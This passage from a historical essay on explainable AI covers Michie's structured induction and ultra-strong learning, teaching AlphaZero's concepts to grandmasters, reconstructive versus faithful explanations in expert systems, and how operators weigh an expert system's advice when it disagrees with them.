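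The accident was a failure of display. No program was advising the operators. They would have understood a single alarm about a pump or a water level, but they had far too many at once and no indication of which mattered. A better arranged control panel might have helped without any change in how a machine represented the problem. The accident does support a narrower claim of Michie and Johnston's, that people can be worse off with more information, which also applies to a program that prints its entire search.

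A closer match is the highly automated mill for rolling hot steel strip that the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens opened at IJmuiden in 1975. It produced less than plants with traditional controls. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation found that the operators did not fully understand the theory behind the control programs. Unsure of themselves, the operators intervened late and sometimes left the control posts unmanned. The designers had also enclosed the path of the strip, so the operators could not see the steel they were rolling.

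The Hoogovens operators faced decisions they could not follow, but they could also no longer see the steel, and the consultants' findings, as Michie and Johnston report them, do not separate the effects of these two changes. The consultants recommended putting operators in closer touch with the process and giving them displays that would help them understand the automation's decisions. They did not propose rebuilding the control programs around the operators' concepts, which is what Michie wanted.

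In a third example, United States forces received three false warnings of a Soviet missile attack within eight months in 1979 and 1980. An operator caused the first by mistakenly loading a training tape, a failed circuit caused the second, and an attempt to reproduce the second apparently caused the third. Michie and Johnston insist that an officer must be able to ask such a system, "What makes you think that?" They are right, but for the first warning, a simple trace back to the tape would have been enough of an answer.

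### The reply that machines need not think like people

Michie and Johnston call the opposing view "technomorphic". According to this view, the best method for a machine depends on what machines do easily, so there is no reason to expect it to be a human method. On this view, a programmer has no reason to copy the limitations of Anatoly Karpov, then world chess champion, who could not search a million positions, or of meteorologists, who could not solve a forecasting model's equations in their heads. Michie and Johnston accept this argument if the only aim is to get the most out of the machine, but they object that people also have to work with the result.

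Medicine offered a practical test of the disagreement. Michie and Johnston contrast MYCIN with a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that gave no explanations. They report that doctors kept using this program only because of pressure from higher authority, since they did not feel confident relying on a black box.

The comparison is awkward for their argument because the program that could not explain its advice was in use with patients, while MYCIN never left the laboratory. They also credit the abdominal-pain program with "potentially life-saving power". If that was correct, a doctor who ignored its advice because it came without an explanation could have harmed patients. Their account shows at most that some doctors disliked using the program. It does not show whether explanations would have helped them recognise when it was wrong. Later experiments examined that question with operators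 who disagreed with advice.

### Structured induction

Building programs that used human concepts required getting those concepts from specialists. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reported that tests at his laboratory had shown the limits of interviewing experts, who could put less of a skill into rules the more complex it was. But experts train apprentices mainly with well-chosen examples, so Michie proposed that a computer should also learn from examples, then print the rules it found so that the expert could criticise them.

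His group used methods based on ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan of Sydney. ID3 receives cases described by a fixed list of attributes, together with the right answer for each. It produces a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an answer:

1. Take a small set of cases and build a tree that classifies all of them correctly.
2. Try the tree on the remaining cases and collect the ones it gets wrong.
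3. Add these to the set, discard the old tree and build a new one.
4. Stop when the tree has handled enough new cases without an error.

Quinlan applied ID3 to an ending with a rook against a knight. The problem was to recognise positions in which the rook's side could make a move that would let it capture the knight or give checkmate on its next turn, whatever the reply. Masters could take half a minute over such a position and were occasionally wrong. From 715 examples described by 49 attributes, ID3 built an accurate tree in 34 seconds. The tree ran five times faster than Quinlan's best search program, which he had spent months writing.

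A chess master who looked at the 177-node tree could make no sense of any part of it. Michie called this "a total blackout". A person had chosen every attribute the tree tested, so evidently a tree that uses human terms must also combine them in a way people can follow.

Michie's solution, known as structured induction, was to divide the problem before the computer began to learn. An expert splits it into subproblems, and splits those again if necessary. The computer then learns a small decision tree for each subproblem, and the answer from a lower tree becomes a single test in the tree above.

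Two Edinburgh researchers, Tim Niblett and Alen Shapiro, tried this on the ending of king and pawn against king. They started with a complete table, as opaque as Thompson's, that recorded only whether each position was lost or drawn for the side without the pawn. The main tree they obtained had just six tests. The first test is whether the pawn can reach the last row without its king's help, however the other side plays. If the answer to any of the six is yes, the position is lost; otherwise it is drawn. Each test had its own smaller tree, and Michie and Johnston write that the whole made excellent sense to a chess expert.

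Shapiro then worked with the chess master Danny Kopec on a harder ending, in which White has a pawn one step from becoming a queen and Black has a rook. They described positions with 35 attributes, and the program produced nine rules. According to the top rule, White wins when moving first if White can safely capture the rook, or if none of the following is true:

- Black has a simple way to delay the pawn.
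- A Black piece controls the square on which the pawn would become a queen.
- Black has a good delayed threat of a skewer, an attack on one piece that exposes another behind it.

A player who wants to know why a position is not a win might learn of a skewer threat, then read the lower rule that defines one. MYCIN's HOW command also took a physician down through the rules. In Shapiro and Kopec's program, each step down corresponds to a question a chess player would naturally ask.

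However, a specialist still has to do much of the work. Kopec helped choose the attributes and supplied the examples, and the computer found the combinations of attributes that fitted the examples. The method therefore doesn't help with the part of Thompson's table that baffled Berliner and Day, unless someone can first find concepts that describe it.

Readable rules did not always perform worse. In the 1970s researchers in Illinois compared two sets of rules for diagnosing 19 diseases of soybean plants. Rules written with a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, were right in 83 percent of 376 new cases. Rules that a computer had learned from 307 examples got only one of the new cases wrong. Jacobsen improved his own set until it reached 93 percent, then adopted the computer's rules for his own reference.

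Meteorology, which the technomorphic argument had used as an example, also provided a counterexample. WILLARD, a storm-forecasting program, consisted of 30 small rules learned from about 140 examples and could explain its reasoning in full. Michie reports that it compared favourably with the national forecasting centre over a number of test cases. His report is brief and he advocates the method, but it suggests that explanation doesn't always require a loss of accuracy.

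### A test for whether people can use the knowledge

The Edinburgh researcher Ivan Bratko used a computer to help produce six rules for the ending of king and rook against king. The player first makes sure not to lose the rook or give stalemate, then looks for a way to force mate in two moves. Failing that, the player tries to shrink the area open to the enemy king, then to bring their own king closer, then to make a waiting move that doesn't worsen the position. The last resort is to place the rook between the two kings. Michie and Johnston wrote that a child could learn these rules and play the ending as skilfully as a master, but they describe no trial with children.

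In 1988 Michie turned this kind of claim into something that researchers could test. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarise his three criteria for a program that learns:

- **Weak:** its predictions improve as it receives more data.
- **Strong:** it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the data.

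Quinlan's 177-node tree was symbolic, so by this wording it met the strong criterion. It would have failed the ultra-strong criterion if other players found it as hard to understand as the master did.

Muggleton and colleagues found no record of anyone trying to meet the ultra-strong criterion in the 30 years since Michie proposed it. Their trial involved 43 cognitive-science students at Osnabrück who knew logic and the programming language Prolog. The invented material looked like chemistry but had the same structure as the rule that a grandparent is a parent of a parent, with meaningless two-letter names in place of people.

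One group of 22 students first tried to find the rule from examples. Only one succeeded, and the analysis excludes that student. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven on questions about new cases. They then saw the rules that a learning program, Metagol, had derived from the same examples, and their average rose to 5.24.

The second group of 21 students makes it less likely that practice explained part of this rise. They did an unrelated task first, saw the rules without having attempted the problem, and averaged 4.33. The difference between 4.33 and 5.24 was not statistically significant.

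The trial shows that people can apply a rule they could not have discovered, but not that they can judge whether a rule is sound. The rules were correct, and the students only had to follow them. Because the chemistry was fictitious, the rules also had no underlying reasons for the students to understand. Physicians given a rule trace from MYCIN might pass the same test with no idea why the rule was sound.

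A separate experiment in the same paper bears more directly on Michie's belief in familiar concepts. In it, 78 students were given rules about family relations and asked to name the relation each one defined. Those who recognised the rule for "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7 on questions about it, against 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that recognising the concept may have made the questions easier, or that students who were better at the questions may also have been better at naming the relation.

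Michie's criteria also leave out the part of an operator's work that involves giving the machine information. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) objects that they cover communication only from the machine to the person.

An operator often has information that the program lacks. A program could be excellent at teaching by Michie's standard and still have no way to accept an operator's correction.

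### When correct explanations did harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues looked for cases in which a learned rule makes people perform worse. They began with noughts and crosses, but three trials showed no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the information overwhelmed the school pupils.

The researchers then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins correspond exactly to those of the original game, but players are less likely to notice the similarity.

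A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three of the player's own moves. Its rules used the idea of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty:

- **Win in one:** complete a line.
- **Win in two:** move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none.
- **Win in three:** move so that you have exactly one pair and your opponent's reply removes it, leaving a position that you can win in two.

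Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose initial scores were near the average. Half practised on examples with the right answers marked. The other half also received explanations based on the rules, in words and pictures. On new questions about two-move wins, the group with explanations did better than the group without (p = 0.028). For one-move wins, the explanations made no difference. For three-move wins, the people who received explanations got worse (p = 0.005).

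All the explanations were correct, even the harmful ones. Ai and colleagues proposed that an explanation helps only if it lies within a "cognitive window", which has two limits. First, applying the rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The rule for one-move wins fails this test because a player can just look for the winning move.

The second limit concerns how many possible rules a learner would have to search through. They estimated this number as

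mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n),

where n is the number of clauses in the rule, m the number of patterns a clause can follow, p the number of basic concepts and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the Island Game m was 4, and p and j were both 2. Two clauses give 1,024 possibilities and four give about a million. The rule for three-move wins had seven clauses when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion.

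Ai and colleagues estimated the limit from participants' written descriptions of their strategies, putting it at two clauses for the online group and four for a small group of students. The seven-clause rule exceeded both limits. They suggest that people learned part of the rule and then played worse than if they had worked things out for themselves. This is plausible, but they derived the limits from the same participants whose results the limits were meant to explain. They analysed only nine students and found no significant effect either way in that group. The result needs repeating with new players and a limit fixed in advance.

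Even so, the trial adds to Michie's argument, which treated readability mainly as a property of the program. In the trial, the program's rules used a concept that every participant had learned, but the longest of these rules still did harm.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Its knowledge is in the numerical connections of a neural network, which it combines with a search, so it has no rules to print or table to consult. Yet some of that knowledge corresponds to human ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

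Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for ideas that human players did not already have. Their method had four main steps:

1. Take a position in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another, and record the network's activity along both lines.
2. Find a list of weights, v, that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every move. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activity in the two lines, this means v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻. Keep the sum of the sizes of the weights as small as possible, so that most of them are zero. For a plan that works by avoiding something, reverse the inequality.
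3. Collect other positions that fit v and use them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero. Keep v only if that version gets better at new positions of the same kind.
4. Keep v only if patterns from AlphaZero's games describe it better than patterns from human games do.

Schut and colleagues call the surviving lists of weights "concepts". *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the third step eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates and the fourth removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

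Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's move and calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The 2023 version gives the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

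| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, one of them by a single puzzle. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The 2025 paper cautiously says that the results "suggest an improvement".

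In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop directly to a particular square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever, because the advanced pawn gave White something to attack later. The grandmaster then found two of AlphaZero's moves in four new puzzles for the same concept, after finding none in the first four.

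On another concept, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they trusted more familiar strategies.

Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters by example rather than with rules or reasons in words, because they found the concepts difficult to label without oversimplifying them. Michie's experts taught their apprentices the same way. This method depends heavily on the pupil. A grandmaster can work out what a few lines of calculation have in common, but a junior doctor or a new plant controller may not be able to do the equivalent.

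It is also uncertain how far such lessons extend. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues examined only standard chess positions. It studies a different network, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops towards amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. If AlphaZero's concepts are similarly tied to familiar positions, a player who relies on them in unfamiliar ones could make mistakes.

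Michie's criterion still has supporters. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central objective for AI systems that do scientific research, and that the way to test an explanation is to see whether people can use it correctly. The paper is a proposal and reports no new trial.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites evidence from Go, where human players have improved since programs began to beat the best of them. Players can evidently learn from strong moves even when a program gives no reasons for them. The paper predicts that learning will become easier now that AI models can justify their actions in English, which is easier to follow than a search through a million positions. But the ultra-strong criterion measures only whether the player improves, and a player can improve by learning a sound chess principle that the program didn't use to choose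 its move.

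## Whether an explanation must follow the machine's own steps

A physician explaining a diagnosis to a colleague usually gives an argument for the colleague to judge, rather than reciting everything that went through her mind. In the late 1980s some designers wanted expert systems to explain their advice in the same way, by building an argument after reaching an answer. Their opponents thought this would hide a program's mistakes. The dispute was partly about what human experts are doing when they give reasons.

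### What people can report about their own thinking

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected experiments in which people gave wrong reasons for what they had done. In one, researchers asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the researchers suggested that position had affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

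Another example came from the psychologist Norman Maier, who had asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found the answer within a minute. Few credited the hint, and one, a psychology professor, instead described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

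Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the real one. Such an explanation can still be right when the real cause is also the obvious one.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what researchers ask for and when. People can report what is passing through their short-term memory, so thinking aloud while solving a problem gives usable evidence, and it may slow the work but doesn't much change it. Many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson cited had instead asked people for causes afterwards, which invites guessing. As people become expert, though, more of their work becomes recognition, and someone who recognises a pattern is aware of the result but not the steps, so a dermatologist who knows a rash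 at sight can report little besides its name.

These findings make interviews a doubtful source for a program meant to reason as experts do. A specialist may state a rule that is medically sound but not use it to decide. A recording of the specialist at work, like those Clancey and Letsinger made of Beckett, is better evidence of which facts the specialist considered and in what order, though it still leaves out whatever the specialist did by recognition.

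### The Dreyfus objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, went further in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They described five stages of skill, from novice to expert, and claimed that rules belong to the early ones. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver does it by feel, without consulting a rule, because the situation resembles thousands of earlier ones.

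To test the idea, they had the International Master Julio Kaplan play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that a strong player can play well without much conscious analysis. But Kaplan's brain may still have been following rules he was unaware of, and he was only one player.

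The brothers also thought that knowledge engineers had trouble with interviews because an expert pressed for rules goes back to the ones he learned as a beginner and no longer uses. If so, a program built from those rules should perform like a competent beginner. MYCIN's results on the meningitis cases count against that prediction, at least in a narrow field. The brothers' claim about explanation holds up better, because a program can match specialists' performance using rules that no specialist follows. Its rule trace would then be a poor account of expertise, even though it accurately described the program.

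Some writers saw no reason for programs to imitate experts. Vlaanderen (1994), in *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge*, called the attempt the "imitation fallacy" and pointed out that nobody calls a hammer an artificial fist. Like Michie, however, Vlaanderen wanted programs to process information in ways compatible with human thinking.

Slatter, in *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design*, rejected both complete imitation of an expert and none at all. A complete copy would share the expert's difficulty with probabilities, and it could not combine several specialists who reason differently. But any program that contains an expert's knowledge will resemble the expert to some degree, whether or not its designers intend it. Slatter also mentions designers who stored knowledge in the form that ran most efficiently and translated it into a more natural one only for the user.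 If an explanation can present knowledge in a different form from the one the program uses, it could also present a different argument.

### REX and the sliding dam

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, took that further step. They complained that existing explanations were little more than traces, which suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it. Their program, REX, produced a reconstructed explanation, meaning an argument for a conclusion built separately from the process that reached it. Lacave and Diez describe its stages:

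1. The expert system solves the case and leaves a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter selects which clues to pass on.
3. The explainer searches its own store of knowledge about the subject for concepts that connect and justify those clues.
4. A last module turns the result into English.

The filter controlled how closely the explanation followed the expert system's reasoning. If it passed on nearly everything, the explainer had to stay close to that reasoning. If it passed on only the facts of the case and the conclusion, the explainer could use any line of reasoning that connected them.

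The main example was a concrete dam under too great a load. Engineers had found broken pipes in the foundation, slow drainage, high uplift pressure (water under the dam pushing it upwards) and movement of the dam downstream. The expert system concluded that water was eroding the soil beneath the dam. The explainer then had to connect erosion with the four findings, and its knowledge of causes supplied the links:

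1. Erosion of the soil breaks the drainage pipes.
2. Water drains slowly through broken pipes.
3. Water that cannot drain away builds up pressure under the dam.
4. The pressure lifts the dam slightly, so it slides downstream.

An engineer can check this argument by sending someone to look at the pipes, or object that a sliding dam might break its own pipes, which would reverse part of the chain. She can do both without knowing which rules the expert system used, or in what order.

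But the English text was in the first person and described making an initial hypothesis, looking for causes and reaching a conclusion. A reader would naturally take it for an account of how the expert system had found the answer. The text could have presented the same four links as an argument for the conclusion, without suggesting that anyone had reasoned that way.

### The case for reconstruction

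Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, defended the method as the one that human experts use. Citing Ericsson and Simon, he argued that experts cannot remember many details of how they solved a problem, so they combine what they do remember with other knowledge, such as textbook knowledge. He thought this freedom might partly explain why human explanations are so good.

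The comparison with human experts supports less than Wick wanted. The professor who pictured monkeys also combined a partial memory with other material, and his vivid explanation left out the cause. Listeners will find reconstructed reasons familiar because experts give them too, but this doesn't show that the reasons are reliable.

Wick also made two practical arguments. Engineers could choose the best method for solving a problem without worrying whether users could follow it, since the explainer could substitute an easier one. And an attempt to justify an answer might turn up something the original reasoning had missed. For example, if a program had learned a rule from experience, looking for a reason behind the rule might reveal exceptions to it.

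The strongest argument is that a user can judge a good argument on its merits, whatever its origin. Otto Kühn and Andreas Birk built a program on this principle at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, describe RIETO, which explained plans for shaping metal parts on a lathe. A plan specifies each cut, with its tool, speed and depth. RIETO made no use of the steps by which the planning program had arrived at these. When a user asked why a feature of the plan had a certain value, it searched the knowledge base for a rule that passed four tests:

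1. The rule's conclusion is about that feature.
2. The rule applies to this workpiece.
3. The rule agrees with the plan as a whole.
4. The rule fits the case more closely than other candidates do.

In a sample session, the user asks why a cutting insert has size 15. RIETO displays a rule recommending a square insert of that size for cuts with a medium chip section. The user can then ask for the reason behind the rule and for its source, a basic textbook on lathing.

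RIETO could also produce arguments against the plan. If no rule passed the third test, it reported that it could not justify the value and listed the rules that favoured another value. A user could also propose an alternative, such as a cutting speed of 800 where the plan had 500. RIETO then sorted the relevant rules into those that supported only the plan's value, those that supported only the user's, and those that allowed both. If every argument favoured the user's value, RIETO accepted that value. Because it needed only the plan and the knowledge base, it could do the same for a plan written by a person.

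Kühn and Birk asked whether an explanation of this kind deceives the user. They answered that developers need a trace to verify that the program works correctly, but users mainly need to know how good the solution is. They distinguished the solution that works best in practice (S<sub>O</sub>), the one the planning program gives (S<sub>P</sub>) and the one with the most convincing arguments in its favour (S<sub>E</sub>). How far S<sub>P</sub> and S<sub>E</sub> each lie from S<sub>O</sub> matters more to the user than the gap between S<sub>P</sub> and S<sub>E</sub>. They expected S<sub>E</sub> to be better than S<sub>P</sub>, since the explainer could apply all its knowledge to a single feature, while the planner probably had to ignore some knowledge to finish a plan at all.

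They do not test this expectation, and it calls for caution because the planner and the explainer shared a knowledge base. A false rule about cast iron could produce both a bad cutting speed and a persuasive argument for it. The third test also favours the existing plan. A user who only asks "why?" sees a rule that supports the plan even if a more specific rule opposes it. Questions that bring out opposing rules are much more useful for catching mistakes, but the user has to think to ask them.

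### Swartout's demand for fidelity

William Swartout held the opposing view, and Moore and Paris took their requirement of fidelity from him. In their strict version, the text of an explanation must come directly from the knowledge the program used to solve the problem. XPLAIN met this standard because it justified each step from the same record that had produced the step. REX did not, because its explainer had separate knowledge.

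An explainer's separate knowledge can go out of date, as canned text does, when an engineer corrects a rule in the expert system. More seriously, the explainer can give sound reasoning for a conclusion that the expert system reached through faulty reasoning, so the user never sees the faulty step.

An expert system assesses two hypothetical dams. Under one careless rule, it concludes that the soil is eroding whenever an overloaded dam is more than 50 years old. The first dam is 60 years old and has all four findings from the example. The explainer prints its causal chain, and an engineer inspects the foundation and finds the soil washing away. The conclusion and the argument were both right, although the argument did not mention the dam's age.

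The second dam is also 60 years old. Silt has piled up behind it and is pushing it downstream, and mineral deposits have clogged its drains. The expert system applies the same rule and again concludes that the soil is eroding. Slow drainage and sliding both fit the same chain of reasoning, so the explainer can print nearly the same argument as before. An engineer who checks the pipes will find them intact and reject the argument. An engineer who has grown confident after the first dam may skip this check and order work on the foundation while the silt keeps building up.

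A rule trace for the first dam would have shown the engineer the rule about age, and the engineer could have had it corrected before anyone used the program on the second dam. But age alone is a weak reason to suspect erosion, so an engineer who had only the trace might have rejected the program's correct conclusion about the first dam.

Checking a conclusion is therefore different from checking the system that produced it. A sound reconstructed argument helps an engineer check the conclusion, because it provides claims about the dam to verify, but it is no evidence about whether the program will be right next time. An operator who can verify every important claim may not need that evidence, but one who has ten minutes and cannot inspect the foundation has to rely partly on the program, so how it reached its conclusion matters a great deal.

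### Explanations that simplify without starting again

In *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, Fennel and Johannes accepted that an explanation need not include all of a program's reasoning, but they wanted it to convey at least a "feeling" for how the problem was structured and how the program had searched. They also recommended that engineers write rules in the form "IF, THEN, BECAUSE", so that the reason for each rule would be recorded from the first interviews.

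Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, objected to REX on practical grounds, arguing that finding a causal chain for the user repeats much of the work the expert system has already done. They also criticized Swartout's later framework, saying that developers found its requirement for abstract knowledge onerous and had been slow to adopt it.

Their own program, the Security Assistant, recommended defences for computer systems. As its expert system reasoned, it filled in a second, simpler representation for explanations. In the reasoning, "prevents" linked a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it does so, and any damage that would cancel it. In the simpler representation, "prevents" linked only the defence and the damage. A user could read that a security measure stops illegal logins, which might otherwise lead to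 illegal access and then to someone altering a data file.

The explanation left out details, but its facts came from the same run of the program as the advice, so it needed no second round of reasoning. Omitting details still carried a risk. If the recommendation depended on where a defence was installed, a user who read only the simple version would not know to check the location.

### From reconstruction to rationalisation

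Neural networks sharpened the choice between trace-based and reconstructive explanations, because a complete trace of a network consists of an enormous number of multiplications and additions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review of explanation methods, applies this older distinction to machine learning, in which trace-based explanations are for designers and reconstructive ones give end users a "story" about the features behind a prediction.

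Upol Ehsan, Brent Harrison and colleagues took the second option about as far as it can go in *Rationalization* (2018). Their program played Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. It had learned by trial and error to estimate the future reward from each move. The explanations came from elsewhere:

1. People played the game and described aloud why they made each move.
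2. The researchers paired each remark with the state of the game and the move.
3. They trained a second neural network, of a type used for translation, to turn a state and a move into a remark.
4. When the program moved, the second network produced what a human player might have said.

The researchers defined rationalisation as explaining a program's behaviour as if a person had done it, and did not claim that it revealed how the program had decided. People who watched the game were more satisfied with a program that gave these explanations than with one that only announced its moves or one that displayed its numerical estimates.

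Satisfaction was the wrong measure for an operator who has to catch mistakes. The Frogger network also gave a viewer less to check than REX did, because REX had to find a causal chain in knowledge that someone had written down, while the network only had to produce the kind of remark that players make. A Frogger viewer can look at the screen to see whether a truck really is coming, but a physician reading a fluent remark about a patient may have no similar way to check it.

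### Rudin's argument for models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposed the use of separate explanations for black box models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model. If it matched the original in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a user cannot tell whether it is right in a given case.

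Her alternative was to use a model that people can read. She disputed the common belief that this costs accuracy, at least for data in which each column means something, such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would be arrested again. On data from Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate. It predicts another arrest within two years if any of the following is true:

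- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

These rules have perfect fidelity because they are the model. A judge can see that the model ignores a defendant's job and family, and can object to its use of sex. Like MYCIN's rules, however, the list leaves out the reasons behind it. It does not explain why a third offence should matter more at 22 than at 30, so a judge cannot tell from it whether a particular defendant is an exception. Rudin's proposal makes the system much easier to check, but it does less to help a judge assess an individual conclusion, and a reconstructed argument might help more with that.

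Her evidence was also strongest for tables of data. For images, she pointed to networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. These networks are readable in a more limited way than a set of three rules.

### The argument since 2019

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg clarified the dispute in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) by separating faithfulness (the term for fidelity in language research) from plausibility (how convincing people find an explanation). They warned that human ratings measure only plausibility, and that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the most dangerous kind. They also thought researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness, since demanding perfection would rule out almost every explanation.

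Language models have since made plausible arguments very easy to produce, and researchers have begun testing whether a model's stated reasoning is what led to its answer.

Other researchers have moved closer to Kühn and Birk's position. Tim Miller, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), proposed that programs give evidence for and against whichever possibilities the user is considering, rather than make a recommendation and then defend it. RIETO did much the same when a user proposed a different cutting speed. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice, and that most explanations don't allow this. A route drawn through a maze is a good explanation by this standard, because anyone can check whether it crosses a wall, regardless of how the program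 found it.

Few decisions that operators face are as easy to verify as the solution to a maze. The argument about the dam is almost as easy to check if the engineer can reach the pipes. If the pipes are under 30 metres of concrete, she can confirm that the argument is coherent but not that it is true, and the program may have relied only on the dam's age.

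## What users did when expert systems contradicted them, 1983 to 2006

An engineer who cannot reach the pipes under a dam may still have her own idea of why the dam is sliding. If the program's diagnosis matches hers, its explanation will rarely change what she does. The explanation matters most when the diagnoses differ, and some arithmetic shows how much it must then achieve.

Suppose an operator answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, an expert system answers them correctly 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the possible combinations occur this often:

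| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 72 | 8 |
| Operator wrong | 18 | 2 |

They disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of those, or 69 percent. An operator who always obeys the system gets 90 cases right. If q is the fraction of disagreements in which the operator ends up on the right side, overall accuracy is

0.72 + 0.26q,

which is above 0.90 only if q is above 0.69. An operator who settles disagreements by tossing a coin gets 85 cases right. With an explanation good enough to raise q to 0.60, the operator beats the coin but still gets fewer than 88 right, and would have done better to obey. Even perfect judgment in every disagreement gives only 98, because nothing alerts the operator to the two cases where both are wrong.

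The more accurate the system, the more often the operator has to pick the right side in a disagreement to outperform it. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, the operator has to do so in more than 83 percent of disagreements. Shared errors also raise the required percentage. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 100 cases, and the operator, who learned the subject from the same specialists who supplied the rules, is also wrong in eight of those ten. They then disagree in only 14 cases, the system is right in 12 of them, and the operator can get at most 92 of the 100 cases right.

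### Two ways to be wrong

In a disagreement, an operator can fall into over-reliance by giving way when the system is wrong, or into under-reliance by standing firm when it is right. Here are four imaginary operators facing the same 26 disagreements:

| Operator | Gives way when the system is right (of 18) | Stands firm when the system is wrong (of 8) | Right answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 18 | 0 | 90 |
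| Never gives way | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Sceptical | 9 | 7 | 88 |
| Discriminating | 16 | 5 | 93 |

The sceptical operator catches seven of the system's eight errors and still does worse than the one who always obeys. The discriminating operator catches fewer errors but rejects much less good advice. (The totals treat every mistake as equally serious. If accepting wrong advice could kill a patient and rejecting right advice only costs an extra test, the sceptic may be the better physician.)

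In 1985, David Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh, described the operator's task in *Cognitive Technologies* using two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell right advice from wrong. The response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before accepting or rejecting the advice, given the consequences of each kind of mistake.

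An explanation can affect the operator's sensitivity or criterion. If it only makes the operator more willing to accept the system's advice, it has shifted the criterion, and the operator will accept more right advice and more wrong advice. In the example above, an operator with no sensitivity cannot get more than 90 cases right, whatever the criterion. Woods observed that very little was known about what made people good at this task, or how their performance changed with their expertise and the depth of the explanation.

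### Why researchers measured acceptance

Most early experiments on explanation measured whether users accepted advice or thought well of it. Designers had reason to care about this, because physicians in the Stanford survey had rated explanation above every other ability, and people often ignore good advice from computers. *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (decision support system) (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) describes experiments in which students kept ignoring good advice from planning and forecasting programs, even when they could see that the program was doing better than they were, and when they earned money for good results.

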